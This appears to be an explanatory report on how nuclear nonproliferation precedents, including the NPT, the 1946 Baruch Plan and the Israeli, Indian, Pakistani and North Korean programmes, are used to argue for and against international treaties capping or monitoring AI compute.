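# Nuclear nonproliferation precedents cited for and against an AI compute treaty

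## What would an AI compute treaty borrow from nuclear nonproliferation?

A compute treaty is a proposed international agreement that would cap, license or monitor large uses of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of that power comes from specialised chips in data centres, which are expensive and which only a few companies can make. Some researchers therefore think governments could track the chips and decide who gets them, roughly as governments already do with the enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs. For this reason, several draft compute treaties borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970.

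Governments are still far from any such treaty. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The agreement promises some outside testing but sets no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

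Two proposals borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in very different ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let large training runs continue but sell advanced chips only to states that regulate them properly.

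### The bargain of 1968

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (since succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. In Article I, they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire them.

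In return for renouncing nuclear weapons, the other states get commitments on civilian nuclear energy and disarmament. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how for it. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or warhead limit and doesn't provide for inspections. The renunciation in Article II, by contrast, binds a state from the day it joins and comes with inspections. Even so, the treaty has 191 parties, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

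Promises alone would not have been reassuring, so Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the article. Article III also bars all parties from supplying fissile material, or equipment made specially for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adds common controls on nuclear goods and technology that a buyer could use for weapons.

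Nuclear inspections and export controls depend on the backing of the great powers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, relays an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping more states from getting the bomb. The great powers have since used their influence to enforce nonproliferation. Scher and colleagues give the example of Iran. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme several times, and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

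### Leaving, and never joining

Article X of the NPT lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The clause largely repeats one in the 1963 test-ban treaty, but adds that the state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and must say which events it means. The withdrawal doesn't require anyone else to accept the state's reasons. The article also doesn't require a departing state to give back what it acquired as a member, a gap that matters in the case of North Korea.

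A state may also stay out of a treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and under Article 35 the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it when they built nuclear weapons.

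The consent rule still lets treaty members bind themselves in how they deal with outsiders, and compute treaties depend on this. The export condition in Article III of the NPT affects states that never signed, but it places a duty only on the seller. An outsider can also consent to part of the system. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet IAEA inspectors work there under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, where Taiwan matters much more because it makes most of the world's AI chips.

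### A ban on large training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. Its purpose is to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely.

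The draft limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so this limit is below what companies had already used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal, but in addition to being monitored, the developer must report them beforehand, open its code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may keep running, but nobody may train them further using more than 10^23 FLOP.

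To enforce this, the draft controls the chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored facility, and governments have 120 days to find, move and register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule doesn't affect hobbyists. The threshold also fits the training limits. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An unregistered cluster of that size could reach the monitored range, at 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited range, at 10^24.

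That arithmetic changes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the small clusters that the draft leaves unregulated would become dangerous. So the draft also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The NPT has no comparable ban. The drafters instead cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

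The draft treaty also differs from the NPT in the privilege it gives its leading states. The NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons. The draft's training limits bind every party, but the United States and China run the system as the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Inspections of suspected secret sites need the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. To address this, the draft lets each country keep gathering intelligence on the other, and both promise not to interfere.

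States that do not sign would find themselves in a much harder position than the NPT's outsiders:

- Article I reserves to parties the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
- Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. This is slightly weaker than a flat embargo, and it leaves outsiders free to rent monitored chips inside member countries.
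- Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against parties and non-parties alike where there is credible evidence of work toward superintelligence. As a last resort these include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres.

The sales rule is compatible with the consent rule because it binds only the sellers. Article XII is harder to reconcile with it, because members' promises not to treat such a strike as aggression do not bind a country that never signed. The lawfulness of bombing that country would depend on the general law of self-defence. The draft invokes that law through Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting first. Other states probably would not accept so broad a reading.

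The treaty would also be harder to leave than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three, and in that time give up or permanently disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. The drafters acknowledge that they found no ready precedent for withdrawal terms this strict.

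Scher and colleagues propose such strict terms because they think their agreement could not tolerate even one failure. The NPT has survived the arrival of several new nuclear states, but on their premises a single superintelligence built anywhere would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They write that precedent demonstrates "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and sketch a slower path that would begin with a joint declaration by the United States and China on responsible AI development. At the next stage, the two countries would confidentially tell each other about their high-consequence AI systems every year.

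### Chips for those who comply

Belfield borrows from the civilian half of the nuclear system. His proposed International AI Agency would have the same double mandate as the IAEA, spreading the benefits of the most advanced AI and ensuring that nobody develops it unsafely. It would set common standards, check that states and companies follow them, and share access and skills with countries that lack them. Regulation would start at around 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the other draft bans training.

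The agency's leverage would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would agree not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This is the export condition in Article III of the NPT, applied to chips instead of fissile material. Access to chips would be the reward for compliance, and losing it would be the penalty. Belfield thinks the penalty would be effective because each new generation of chips outperforms the last, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

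He expects the system to grow over years or decades, as the nuclear one did. The agency would build on national AI safety institutes' tests of new models and on standards that governments agree at summits. It would then check companies' published policies, and finally visit data centres. He notes that the IAEA had no model agreement for its present inspections until thirteen years after its founding. For chips, the first step is a registry of who owns which ones, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Audits would come next, followed by security features built into the chips. Finally, exporters would refuse to supply states outside the agency.

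Belfield admits that controls encourage smuggling and push those excluded to build their own chips or find methods that need less compute. Excluded countries may also resent the controls, as many resent the division between nuclear haves and have-nots. His largest concession is that he thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The agreement grows out of export controls that the United States aimed mainly at China in 2022.

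This strains the comparison with the NPT more than he acknowledges. The Soviet Union was one of the NPT's three depositary governments, and the treaty worked because both superpowers wanted it. A chip agreement without China would look more like CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which Western countries withheld strategic goods, including semiconductors, from the Communist bloc. Such an agreement may still be worth having, but it would be an instrument of one side, and it would have no obvious counterpart to Article VI, which commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament.

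### What the comparison is for

Both proposals use nuclear history as a model. A common objection is that AI is too unlike a bomb for this to work, because it is software, private companies build it, and it has uses across the whole economy. To test how widely that objection applies, Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web by keyword for English-language studies and reports, and added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that did not engage with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or dealt with extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

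The 43 fall into four problem areas. Some concern the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. Others concern rivalry and strategy between states. Many, including the compute treaties, concern international institutions and agreements. The newest area is about using ideas from nuclear power regulation to make AI safe domestically.

Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. It also supplies warnings. Several authors read the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as a lesson in what rivals will not sign. Finally, it widens the range of options that people will discuss, because governments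 once seriously considered giving up control of the world's most powerful weapon.

The finding is persuasive as an account of how scholars argue, though her selection rules tilt the sample toward people who found the history useful. A critic who dismisses the analogy in a few pages, without working through a nuclear case or recommending anything, would not be among the 43. The review also records which lessons authors draw but does not test whether those lessons are right. The distinction between uses matters for a compute treaty because a warning from 1946 can hold even if chips are nothing like uranium, while a clause that copies the NPT's export condition can work only if governments can find and withhold chips, as they can uranium.

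## Why did the 1946 plan to control atomic energy fail?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for possible lessons about governing AI. Their working paper for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI covers 1944 to 1951 and relies mostly on historians' accounts. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that the plan faced several obstacles and removing one would probably have left enough others to defeat it.

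### The design

Scientists asked for international control before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. After Hiroshima the idea spread quickly, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study international control.

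A group of consultants wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 for the US State Department, which had asked them for a plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. The report's premise was that inspection alone would not be enough. As long as governments ran their own uranium plants, an inspector would have to guess what each government meant to do with the product. If only an international body were allowed to run such plants, anyone else who had one would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

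The consultants therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's fissile material, run the mines and refineries, and carry out every "dangerous" activity, meaning anything with a military application, including weapons research. States could keep civilian reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its own plants across many countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized what was on their territory, no country would gain a large advantage.

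Part of the plan relied on denaturing, an unproven method of mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that it could be used in a power station but not in a bomb. Other scientists attacked the idea soon after publication, and it never worked as hoped. The plan was also vague about the American arsenal. The United States would hand over its bombs last, but the consultants did not say when it would stop making them, or whether the UN would keep or destroy them. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that the consultants left this open on purpose because their supporters disagreed about it.

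### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and made large changes:

- The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
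- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies would do the mining and refining instead of the Authority.

A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance, and the Council's permanent members would keep their veto. Historians doubt that the Soviets expected anyone to accept this.

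Baruch fought hardest over the Security Council veto, which was mostly irrelevant. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace argued publicly that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, up to declaring war, and a veto could not stop them. But Baruch had little room to give way, because he had told the American public so often that the veto mattered.

By the middle of 1946 the US government had lost hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan in December, with ten countries in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, as does *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a retelling aimed at the debate over pausing AI. But the count of twelve matches the Commission's membership at the time, while the Council had only eleven members.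 The abstentions were therefore not a legal veto, though they made it plain that the plan would meet one in the Council.

Neither side slowed its bomb programme during the talks. The world's stock of atomic weapons grew from under 20 in 1947 to over 10,000 by 1959.

### Obstacles that better diplomacy would not have removed

The plan failed partly because of ordinary mistakes, such as Baruch's fixation on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe also identify two problems that even skilled negotiators would have faced.

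One reason the plan failed was the order of its steps. The United States would have to give up its bombs and factories, and the Soviet Union would have to reveal how far its research had got and how much uranium it had. They could not do this at the same moment, because the international Authority had to exist before it could take anything over, so one side had to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would reveal their mines and plants at the start, and the Americans could then abandon the plan, keeping their bombs and a good list of targets. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviets had to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, because the Americans would give up their bombs within three months while the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden and could carry on.

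The earlier American plans did move gradually, but smaller, alternating steps would not have fully solved this problem because some steps are hard to divide. Once a government reveals the location of a factory, it cannot take that information back, and a country with even a few bombs still has a monopoly if its rival has none. The two sides also disagreed about how much each concession was worth, so no sequence would have looked balanced to both.

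The other problem was monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough monitoring for each side to notice cheating in time, but monitoring also reveals information that would be useful in a war. A deal is possible only if each country can safely allow enough monitoring for the other to catch cheating.

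In 1946, probably no level of inspection would have been acceptable to both the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was vast and closed, so the Americans would have needed wide access to be sure that it had no secret plant. That access would have been dangerous for Stalin. US war planners had great difficulty finding targets in the Soviet Union, and inspections would have revealed some. Openness might also have weakened Stalin's hold on the country.

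A compute treaty would face milder versions of both problems. The United States and China both have large data centres and advanced models, so they could make the same kind of disclosure on the same day. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives all parties the same 120 days to register their chips. But it lets existing models keep running, so the country with the best models at the time would keep its advantage. Whether countries would tolerate monitoring depends on how much an inspector has to see inside a data centre, which is partly an engineering question.

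### Two governments that did not want it enough

Many American officials only weakly preferred international control. Bombs were a cheap way to counter the much larger Soviet army, and some officials hoped they would be useful in diplomacy. Few worried about an arms race, because most expected the United States to stay ahead for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb.

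His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that a joint trust controlled 97% of world output. Because the effort was secret, few people could question the conclusion he drew from it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run American wartime science, were far more accurate when they warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Secrecy also kept American officials from knowing how few bombs their own country had. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

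Stalin wanted international control even less. Historians think that by August 1945 he had fully committed himself to building a bomb and was unlikely to accept any scheme that stopped him. Forty years later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have kept his bomb programme going, and that Stalin knew Truman would not disarm either. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of Soviet spies in early 1946, ended what trust remained.

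Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine the plan succeeding only in very different circumstances. Stalin might have died in late 1945 and left successors willing to accept a junior position. The United States and the Soviet Union might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Leaders might have cared far more about the long run. Or the United States might have stopped the Soviet atomic programme by force or threats.

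Using or threatening force against the Soviet Union had serious support. Generals including Curtis LeMay favoured preventive war, and the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to bomb Soviet atomic facilities if the Soviets rejected an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also argued for threatening war. The United States did neither, partly because the public was tired of fighting and partly because officials thought they had plenty of time. It also lacked the means, with only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to drop them. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army overran Europe.

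Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Truman might have considered a strike before 1949 if he had had better intelligence. As evidence, they write that he briefly considered one in 1953, after the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb. This cannot be right, because the test was in August 1953 and Truman had left office in January. If a president considered a strike in response, it was Dwight Eisenhower, so the episode is not evidence of what Truman might have done earlier.

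### What advocates and skeptics take from it

Advocates of a compute treaty can point out how far the plan got. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and formally offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a frightening new technology arriving during political upheaval, when normal politics seemed to have failed. They also stress that hard-headed officials backed the plan as well as idealists. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for new technologies, while admitting that it has no modern precedent.

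This is good evidence that a radical plan can become policy, but much weaker evidence that a rival will sign one. Some of the cynics supported the plan because they expected to do well if it failed. Baruch and his team thought it was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a worse one because no deal left their country ahead. Others wanted credit for trying, or wanted Moscow to take the blame. The changes that made the plan seem safer to American hawks also made it worse for the Soviets. A compute treaty could easily run into the same problem, with each concession to the US Senate making China less likely to sign.

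The skeptics' reading of the outcome is stronger. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, clearer thinking and better-informed officials would probably not have saved the plan. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more modest lesson, that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than an agency with narrow powers, such as the IAEA. That fits what happened, although the IAEA was not created until eleven years later, when the arms race was well under way.

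Still, nobody can be very sure that failure was inevitable. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians have had relatively little Soviet material to work with. The shortage of Soviet material matters a lot because the claim that no plan could have worked depends heavily on what Stalin would have accepted.

They also list many other differences between the two technologies. Besides the familiar points about private companies and uses across the economy, they note that much knowledge about AI is public and that newcomers face fewer barriers. AI's accident risks are harder to see and probably harder to manage, and it is harder to check what a rival is doing with the technology. Most of these differences make a treaty less likely than in 1946. AI has also not had an event like Hiroshima that showed everyone the danger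 at once.

A few of the differences between 1946 and today favour a treaty. According to a 2021 paper, today's great powers know more about each other than the wartime allies did, and their interests conflict less than American and Soviet interests did in 1946. The first claim still seems right, but the second looks doubtful now that both Washington and Beijing treat leadership in AI as vital to their security.

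### Is 2026 more like 1946 or 1968?

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Hatz, think that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The Soviets did describe the plan this way; one of their scientific advisers wrote in 1946 that any controlling body would in practice be American. But if Stalin was set on having a bomb, a fairer plan would probably have failed as well, so unfairness may not have been the main reason for the rejection, even if it was reason enough.

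They attribute the NPT, by contrast, to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

By that test, conditions in 2026 differ from those in 1968, when the NPT opened for signature. The United States still had roughly three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but each could destroy the other even if attacked first, so more warheads added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop adding to a country's power. The NPT also required little of the superpowers, since it mainly stopped other countries from getting the bomb. It is therefore a fair model for keeping dangerous AI away from third parties, but a poor one for a treaty that limits the United States and China.

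The comparison with 1946 is also imperfect because no country has a monopoly on AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on China and AI policy in the Biden White House, estimates in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead of China's. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union limited strategic weapons only when they were at overall parity or when one had decided that it could not win. His example of the second case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Because China still thinks it can catch up, he wants the United States to widen its lead until China gives up hope and makes a deal.

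At least one case outside the Cold War fits his rule poorly. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped ships that could have given it the strongest fleet in the world, and Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage. The treaty had five parties, so his claim about bilateral deals doesn't cover it. Japan also gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, so unequal terms may be harder to maintain than to agree on.

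The events of 1946 are a harder problem for McGuire. The American lead was then total, and by Groves's count American control of uranium was nearly total too. Stalin still built a bomb as fast as he could rather than conclude that the race was lost. McGuire could answer that China depends on American chips in a way that Stalin never depended on American uranium. His article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from before the Beijing summit of May 2026, estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants to use economic pressure, but to get a mutual deal, because he thinks China will never agree to stay in second place permanently.

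Some skeptics fear the reverse, that a slowdown would help China. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China gains if it tries to speed up while everyone else slows down. In 1946, American officials similarly worried that talks would hold back their programme and let the Soviets catch up. The talks held back neither side, but a signed treaty that only one side obeyed would hold back that side.

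It is also doubtful that Washington has adopted McGuire's strategy. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Mahmood (2026) reports that "US policymakers" want to extend the American lead by up to two years before negotiating with China, but he names no official or document. Parts of the column repeat McGuire's September article almost word for word. The two-year figure also resembles one in an earlier article by McGuire, who wrote that tighter export controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. That article gives only McGuire's own views. Mahmood's claim therefore probably comes from a recommendation by McGuire, a former official, and is not good evidence of US policy.

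Meanwhile the two governments have been talking without a two-year gap. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two leaders agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. This went further than McGuire thought likely, since he had expected the countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to be the only one of its kind. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It avoids the obstacles of 1946 because neither country has to reveal anything or give something up first, but this also leaves each with little way of knowing whether the other is keeping it.

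## What do the nuclear states outside the treaty show?

The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, but nine states now have nuclear weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, broke its safeguards agreement and then announced its withdrawal. Advocates of a compute treaty think four extra states in more than half a century is a good result. Skeptics think the same result would be disastrous for a treaty that has to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

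### Israel

France and Israel secretly negotiated a nuclear agreement in 1957, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The agreement led to a reactor near Dimona that needed heavy water, which Norway secretly agreed to sell in 1959. Norway and the United States were the only exporters of heavy water in the early 1960s, and both restricted it to peaceful use. The Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters* concludes that heavy water was the one ingredient Israel could not get without breaking its word.

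The US government discovered the reactor in late 1960, after missing earlier warning signs. American experts visited several times in the following years, but Israel controlled what they saw. By 1967 Israel had a nuclear device.

In 1969 senior American officials were close to a consensus that Israel's nuclear programme was a threat, but President Nixon overrode them, as Burr and Cohen (2014) found in declassified records. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) describes his conclusion that Washington could tolerate an undeclared Israeli bomb. Historians believe that in September Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. No written record of this understanding has surfaced. Israel still does not acknowledge its arsenal, and it faced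 almost no penalties for building it.

### India and Pakistan

India got its first plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. In May 1974 India exploded a device and called it a peaceful nuclear explosive. The label was partly a legal defence, because India's agreements with the suppliers did not expressly rule out peaceful explosions. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to prevent a repeat.

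India tested again in May 1998, and this time called the devices weapons. The United States imposed sanctions, began easing them within months and lifted most of the rest in 2001. By 2008 the United States wanted India as a partner against a rising China. It persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. In return, India, which had faced restricted nuclear trade for 34 years, put its civilian reactors under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test, but kept its weapons.

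Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Its main source of technology was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms. China also helped, probably by supplying a bomb design.

American sanctions on Pakistan depended heavily on events in Afghanistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it after the Soviet invasion, when it needed Pakistan as a supply route for the Afghan resistance. It cut off aid again in 1990, the year after the Soviet army left. It imposed further sanctions after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and President George W. Bush lifted most of them in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

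The Wire reports that India now has about 190 warheads and Pakistan 170. The network run by Pakistan's A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and his laboratory bought missile technology from North Korea. A chip embargo could likewise push excluded countries to trade with each other.

### North Korea

The Soviet Union helped North Korea build its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) dates North Korea's own programme to 1979, when work began on a small reactor that could produce plutonium. North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but took more than six years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022), North Korea tied the agreement to the removal of American nuclear weapons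 from South Korea.

When IAEA inspections began in 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said came from 89 defective fuel rods. Within months the inspectors found signs of more. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before the notice ran out.

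According to the disarmament foundation Ploughshares, the United States was prepared to strike North Korean nuclear sites during the crisis. Instead, the two countries reached a deal in October 1994, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze ended in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its three months' notice in 1993.

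North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006 and another in 2009, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after each. The International Peace Institute (2010) listed the country's status within the treaty among the issues members still had to deal with. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

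Defenders of the NPT sometimes make the doubtful claim that no member has ever built a nuclear weapon. No member has tested one since joining as a non-nuclear state, but North Korea may have built one before it left in 2003. In January 1994 the director of the CIA estimated that it might already have made one or two. A week before it left, a State Department official said that American intelligence believed it had nuclear weapons, although the CIA said publicly only that it had produced enough plutonium for them. That April, North Korea told American diplomats that it had them.

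Nobody outside North Korea can be sure when it built its first nuclear weapon. Even if it did so only after leaving the treaty, that is a poor defence of the treaty, because North Korea separated plutonium and broke its safeguards agreement while it was still a member. Inspectors noticed the problem quickly, but enforcement then failed because nobody could make North Korea comply by any means they were willing to use.

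### Nine instead of twenty

Advocates often compare today's nine nuclear states with a forecast by President John F. Kennedy. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, he said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By the end of 1975 there were six, or seven if India's device counts.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and he said his forecast might come true "unless we are successful". Other forecasts were also much lower. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, reviews several in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. The CIA at one point expected only one new nuclear power between 1966 and 1976. Israel and India both became nuclear powers, one more than forecast. A year after India's test, the agency listed ten more candidates,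 but only a few of them became nuclear powers.

A secret study that reached Kennedy in February 1963 is a better test because it named countries. It expected eight new states to have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four eventually built a bomb, though not all by that date. None of those four had a reliable nuclear ally. Of the four that held back, Australia, Japan and West Germany were under American protection, and Sweden was neutral.

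This pattern suggests that alliances did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud also gives them a large role, along with export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against the bomb. He thinks most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of having a bomb and decided that they did not want one. He writes that the treaty in its early years was like a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Membership figures can't show how much the treaty itself restrained countries, because those that don't want a bomb are the readiest to promise not to build one.

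South Africa built six warheads outside the treaty, decided to give them up around 1989, and joined the NPT in 1991 after dismantling them. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white government was preparing to negotiate the end of its rule. The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed, but it had decided to disarm for other reasons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic help and security promises. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, so states will probably be less willing to accept such promises.

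The treaty still let neighbours see that they were all holding back and gave exporters a common rule for refusing sales, which alliances could not do. A compute treaty could do both, but it would have more trouble replacing what the alliances provided. A country under American protection could give up the bomb and still feel safe, but it is less clear what would compensate a country for giving up advanced AI. Another difference is that most countries had no strong reason to want a bomb, unlike Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which each feared a particular enemy, whereas almost every country can expect to benefit from better AI.

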